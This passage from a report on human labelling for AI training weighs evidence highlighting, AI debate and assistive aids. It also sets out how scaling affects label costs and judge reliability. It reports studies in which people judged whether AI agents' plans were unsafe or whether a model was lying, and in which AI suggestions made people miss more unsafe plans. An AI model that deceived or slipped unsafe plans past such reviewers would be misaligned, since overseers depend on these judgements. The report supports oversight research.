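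The highlighted passages probably matter a lot. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone brought no benefit. The gains may be smaller for tasks like choosing between two marketing plans, because an expert has no single passage to check, as they would for a legal requirement.

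Debate is another possible aid. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. People judged more accurately after debates, reaching 70.1%. AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. This seems to conflict with the finding that weaker AI judges do not correct themselves. One possible explanation is that the answers were in the AI judges' training data. The 2026 experiment allowed for this by measuring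 what judges believed before each debate.

A debate also takes time to read. By the formula above, a debate that raised accuracy from 65% to 70% would be worth reading only if each judgement took less than 1.8 times as long.

### When the help misleads people

An aid can raise experts' accuracy without giving developers any new information. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, experts alone are right 65% of the time, and an aid shows them the AI's answer. If they all copy it, their accuracy rises to 75% and their labels look 2.9 times as informative. But the developers already had the AI's answers and have paid the experts to repeat them.

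*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. Because they made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

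The researchers then showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but people did better on the questions Sonnet got right and worse on the others. Sonnet was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions. Groups without help got 127 of those right, while groups shown its answers got 71. A second aid, which divided each question into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

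On one set of fact-checking questions, the three suggested answers cut accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, perhaps partly because the assistant could not search the web. The share of detailed but unsafe plans for AI agents that people failed to recognise rose from 10.3% to 18.8%. But the same aid raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to prove that the aids caused the changes, although an earlier experiment had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's top two answers to difficult questions were 17.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they showed no significant improvement, and 61% adopted its wrong suggestion.

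*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that people shown an AI's judgement did worse than unaided people on the questions the AI got wrong. Showing them two contrasting judgements in a debate seemed to reduce this problem. Before adopting any aid, developers should test it on questions the AI is known to get wrong, because average accuracy can hide the loss of the corrections they pay people to make.

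### How growth changes the balance

Larger models and longer tasks affect the budget in at least four ways, and they do not all favour the same strategy.

| Change | What it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels cost more | Choosing comparisons carefully | Prices are measured, but savings on hour-long judgements are conjecture |
| Each candidate output takes a longer run | Generating fewer candidates | Rising costs are measured, but the effect on selection is a calculation |
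| Pretrained models know more | Random selection | Conjecture |
| Judges are less reliable | More time per label | Lower agreement is measured, but the benefit of extra time is mostly conjecture |

When a label costs $86, the computation for choosing questions costs almost nothing by comparison. Oh and colleagues' selection rule would pay for itself by saving one label in 30,000. Waiting also matters less, because the 46 seconds that a robot needed to choose a question in Tosser would add 0.7% to a 109-minute judgement. A system could therefore choose each expert's next question using all the answers received so far. It would still need many experts working in parallel, because making 1,000 judgements one after another would take 45 working weeks. However, none of the experiments on selection rules used experts who spent an hour on each judgement, so it is unclear whether the rules would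 save labels on this kind of work.

Many selection rules, however, generate 16 or 30 candidate outputs and show people only two. On the GDPval tasks, one attempt cost about 7 cents with GPT-4o and 76 cents with GPT-5, an elevenfold increase. The table assumes that a label costs $86 and shows what share of the labels a rule with 16 candidates would have to save to break even with random selection, which needs only two.

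| Cost of one candidate | Total per label, two candidates | Total per label, 16 candidates | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.76 | $88 | $98 | 11% |
| $10 | $106 | $246 | 57% |
| $50 | $186 | $886 | 79% |

At GPT-5's price, a modest saving in labels is enough to justify using a rule to choose which outputs to label. If long agent runs cost $50 each, the rule would need to save four out of every five labels, unless the price of judging the runs rose too. Developers can avoid most of this expense by choosing which tasks to run before starting any agents, instead of choosing among finished outputs.

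Oh and colleagues suggest that selection helps less when pretraining is strong, but whether this holds for the largest models is an open question. The savings that Singhal and colleagues found show no clear trend with model size, and both studies used models that are tiny by current standards.

More evidence suggests that judging gets less reliable as models improve. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which every method of supervising a stronger AI succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew. A less worrying explanation for the GDPval result is that the best models of 2025 were approaching the professionals' level, so more of the comparisons were close. If models now do clearly better than professionals, agreement could rise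 again, provided experts can recognise the better work.

The argument for spending more time on each label also depends on whether extra time makes people more accurate. The court audit suggests that it can. Research assistants who spent an average of 14 minutes on each case found serious defects that attorneys who had about four minutes per case had missed. The assistants also had detailed guidelines, and three of them checked every case, so time was not the only difference.

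When judges are unreliable, improving their accuracy may be a higher priority than choosing better questions. A yes-or-no answer that is right 65% of the time provides at most 0.07 bits, however well the question is chosen. A judge who is right 90% of the time would provide more than that even if randomly chosen questions yielded only a fifth of the maximum for that accuracy.
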